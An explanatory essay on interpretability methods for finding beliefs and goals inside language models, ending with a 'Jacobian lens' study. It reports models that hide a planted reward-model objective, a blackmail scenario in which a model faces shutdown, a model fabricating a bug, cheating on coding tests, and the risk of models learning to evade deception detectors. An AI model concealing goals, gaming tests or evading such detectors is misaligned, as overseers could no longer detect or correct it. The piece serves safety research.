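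Philosophers decide what an internal state represents mainly by the information it carries, which probes detect, and by how the system uses it, which interventions test. Harding's tests include both criteria. Chalmers notes that neither seems sufficient alone, because information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often fits several interpretations. He assesses four existing methods.

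| Method | Advantage | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Can locate and edit a single fact | Handles one chosen fact at a time; results depend on wording |
| Probes | Can identify whole propositions | Need examples known to be true or false; don't clearly extend to goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | Can find concepts nobody chose in advance | Find mostly concepts, not propositions or attitudes |
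| Chain of thought | Consists of sentences, which may mention goals | Can misreport or omit the model's internal reasoning |

In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, researchers disrupt a model's representation of "The Eiffel Tower" and then find which activations they must restore for it to answer "Paris" again. They can then edit the layer containing those activations so that the model answers "Rome" and advises people to fly there to see the tower. But given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit therefore changes many of the model's answers without giving it a consistent belief.

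Probes give better evidence of beliefs when researchers combine them with interventions. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes could detect whether a square held a black tile. When researchers changed the activations from "black" to "white", the network made moves consistent with a white tile on that square. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence of a propositional attitude than the probe result alone. Another team recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" by using separate probes for names, for countries and for which name goes with which country. This method still covers only the kinds of proposition researchers chose in advance.

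One sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features. Just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. These features are far from a log of the model's thoughts. For example, a sycophancy feature is active when the model flatters someone, but a model can flatter people without having the goal of flattering them, or even a concept of flattery.

To avoid a debate about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers suggests using "goal" and "belief" in a wider sense that applies even to a thermostat. This is reasonable, but it makes finding a goal less informative, because a thermostat has a goal in this sense but can't make clever plans. A log entry would also have to specify how flexibly the system pursues the goal.

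Beliefs and goals are also hard to infer separately. If a chess program moves its queen to f8, it may aim to win and judge that the move wins, or it may aim to lose and judge that the move loses. If researchers could reverse only its judgement about the move, it would reject the move in either case, so this test wouldn't distinguish the two explanations either. Researchers would need an independent way to tell what the program judges, such as comparing its internal states with positions whose outcome is known.

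### The case against starting from the bottom

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should study high-level properties first because neural networks are complex systems. Meteorologists don't track single molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out almost everything, and will tend to omit unusual cases, where safety problems often arise. They suggest that if a simple explanation were possible, developers could probably have built a much simpler model.

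They also criticise the field's record. Researchers found that a neuron in BERT had a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. Researchers studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, needed months to identify a group of components for one task, and these worked less well when the format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

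Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. For example, a researcher could record a model's activations while it answers honestly and dishonestly, subtract the dishonest average from the honest one, and add the result to the model's activations to make new answers more honest. They say such methods have made models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and have removed dangerous knowledge. They see no need to understand a mechanism in detail before controlling it.

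Their argument about length is convincing against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against explanations of single behaviours, which can cover unusual cases too. OpenAI researchers used a short account of bracket counting to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists. The comparison with meteorology also assumes that researchers already know the right high-level variables. Meteorologists can ignore single molecules because pressure and temperature summarise their combined effect. Nobody has established which variables do this for a language model, and experiments on its internals are one way to find out.

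Many of the failures they list also threaten top-down methods. A direction for honesty may, like the BERT neuron, mean something different on new data. Someone who knows only that adding the direction usually works can't predict when it will fail. DeepMind's decision is good evidence against relying on sparse autoencoders for that task, but it doesn't show that all mechanistic work is useless. DeepMind's standard, that a method should beat a simple baseline on a useful task, is a good one for both approaches. For instance, a representation-engineering method should work better than a prompt asking the model to be honest.

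### Looking for what a model could say

In a more recent study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) combine a top-down definition with detailed interventions to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They compare these concepts to a global workspace, which some neuroscientists think makes a small part of the brain's information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. All their main experiments used Anthropic's own Claude models.

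Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an activation affects the words a model will produce. For each layer, they compute

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

Here h is the residual stream, t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one text. Multiplying an activation by J and passing the result through the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Each word also gets its own direction in the residual stream.

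When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers swap its strength with that of another concept, "ant". If the activation has 3 units along the "spider" direction and 0.5 along "ant", the swap changes "spider" to 0.5 and "ant" to 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer then changes from 8 to 6.

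Across 50 questions that depend on one unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the unstated concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed the answer, 8, and that the swaps don't work merely because the "spider" direction already contains some of that answer.

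The researchers also found these concepts by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They split each average into the part that a few lens directions can express and the remainder. The first part usually accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. That fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's lens directions fixed, so most of the remainder's effect also seems to pass through those directions.

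This is stronger evidence than a successful learned alignment between a network and an algorithm, because nobody trained the lens to make the swaps succeed. The swaps' effect on what a model reports is less surprising, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. Using the same swap, such as France for China, for several different questions worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed mostly when the lens had barely detected the original concept.

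Another experiment shows that a word can appear in the readout without the model using that information for the task at hand. Given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

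The lens can also mislead by omitting a quantity that the model uses. When the model had to continue text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When it had to report a line's length, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer.

### A planted objective and other safety tests

To test methods for finding hidden goals, researchers need a model whose goal they know. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2025. They trained it to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have particular biases, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate. They also trained it to satisfy those biases and hide that it was doing so. Teams then tried to discover the objective, some from the model's behaviour alone and others with access to its internals.

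Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to this model just before it began its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a similar model without the planted objective, or when they applied an older lens, which omits the correction J, to the misaligned model. The lens therefore looks promising for screening, but the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't might have ignored "reward" among many ordinary words.

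The table lists some of the study's safety-related claims and the evidence for each.

| Claim | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a test makes blackmail less likely | Removing words such as "fake" raised attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs | Intervention |
| Training a model to reflect makes it more honest by way of ethical concepts | Dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and rose to 0.22 when researchers removed 176 words | Intervention |
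| A model recognised false search results as an attack | "Fake" and "injection" ranked highly | Correlation |
| A model registers its failure to suppress a thought | "Damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before assistant training | Correlation |
| A planted objective is present even on unrelated prompts | "Reward" and "bias" appeared only in the altered model | Correlation |
| A model that learned to cheat on coding tests intends to deceive on ordinary coding tasks | Words such as "secretly" appeared, but almost never in a comparison model | Correlation |

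In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 manages emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It normally didn't attempt blackmail, and in 71 percent of runs it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs. It still refused to blackmail in most runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. The experiment shows that these directions affect the model's behaviour. But "fake" doesn't always refer to a test. It also appeared when Opus 4.6 decided to invent a software bug, where it seemed to describe the model's own deception.

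For the reflection result, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Removing the ethics-related directions barely changed the original model's score, so removing them doesn't make just any model less honest. On a second test, about hidden deceptive instructions, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

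The readout from the model that learned to cheat is ambiguous. Researchers first trained the model on documents that describe exploiting tests, and words about deception appeared in the lens before it had learned to cheat. Those words might indicate a deceptive goal, or only that the model had learned to associate coding with deception. The same ambiguity affects the model with the planted objective, because its training involved beliefs about reward models as well as the goal of pleasing them. Removing "reward" and "bias" and checking whether the model stopped adding chocolate to recipes would help show whether the words reflect the goal or only the beliefs.

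### What a detector of beliefs or goals would have to pass

These cases suggest that before researchers can say a network has a certain belief or goal, they need a definition that some systems would fail to meet. Defining a goal as "the criterion an agent uses to choose actions" covers almost anything that acts, including a thermostat. A stricter definition might require that changing the represented target redirects the agent's long-term plans in new situations. The small agent in *Searching for Goals* would fail that test.

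Researchers also need cases where they know the right answer. They can plant a goal in a model to create a positive case and use the same model without the goal as a negative case. The negative case should still have learned about the goal's subject. A model that was trained on descriptions of reward-model biases but doesn't try to satisfy them would be a much harder test than one trained without those descriptions.

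A detector must also distinguish a property from similar ones. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of looking for a model's own belief and finding its representation of what the user believes. Suppose a model has seen someone put a key in a box or a drawer, and the user may be mistaken about where it is. A researcher has a direction that seems to represent the belief that the key is in the box.

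| What the model saw | What the user thinks | Score if it tracks the model's belief | Score if it tracks the user's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Box | High | High |
| Box | Drawer | High | Low |
| Drawer | Box | Low | High |
| Drawer | Drawer | Low | Low |

Both interpretations fit perfectly if the test examples include only the first and last rows. The middle rows distinguish between them, and an intervention can then test how the model uses the direction. Changing the model's own belief from "box" to "drawer" should change where it goes to fetch the key, but not where it expects a mistaken user to look. Changing its representation of the user's belief should change only where it expects the user to look.

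Even a detector that passes these tests may miss many cases. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve deception, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900. Only about 8 percent of its 1,089 alarms are correct. The ten missed cases are among almost 99,000 unflagged conversations, so checking a random thousand of those would probably find none. Planted cases give a better estimate of how many cases the detector misses, but only for the kinds of deception researchers thought to plant. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the concepts their lens can detect, as line breaking does.

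Stronger models could make all of this harder. UK AISI's open problems include whether lie detectors still work on more capable models and how training a model against a detector makes the detector less effective. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. Future models might also use concepts that people don't have, or do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Researchers could test for some of these problems by choosing a detector's settings on weaker models and then applying it unchanged to a stronger model in which another team has planted a goal.
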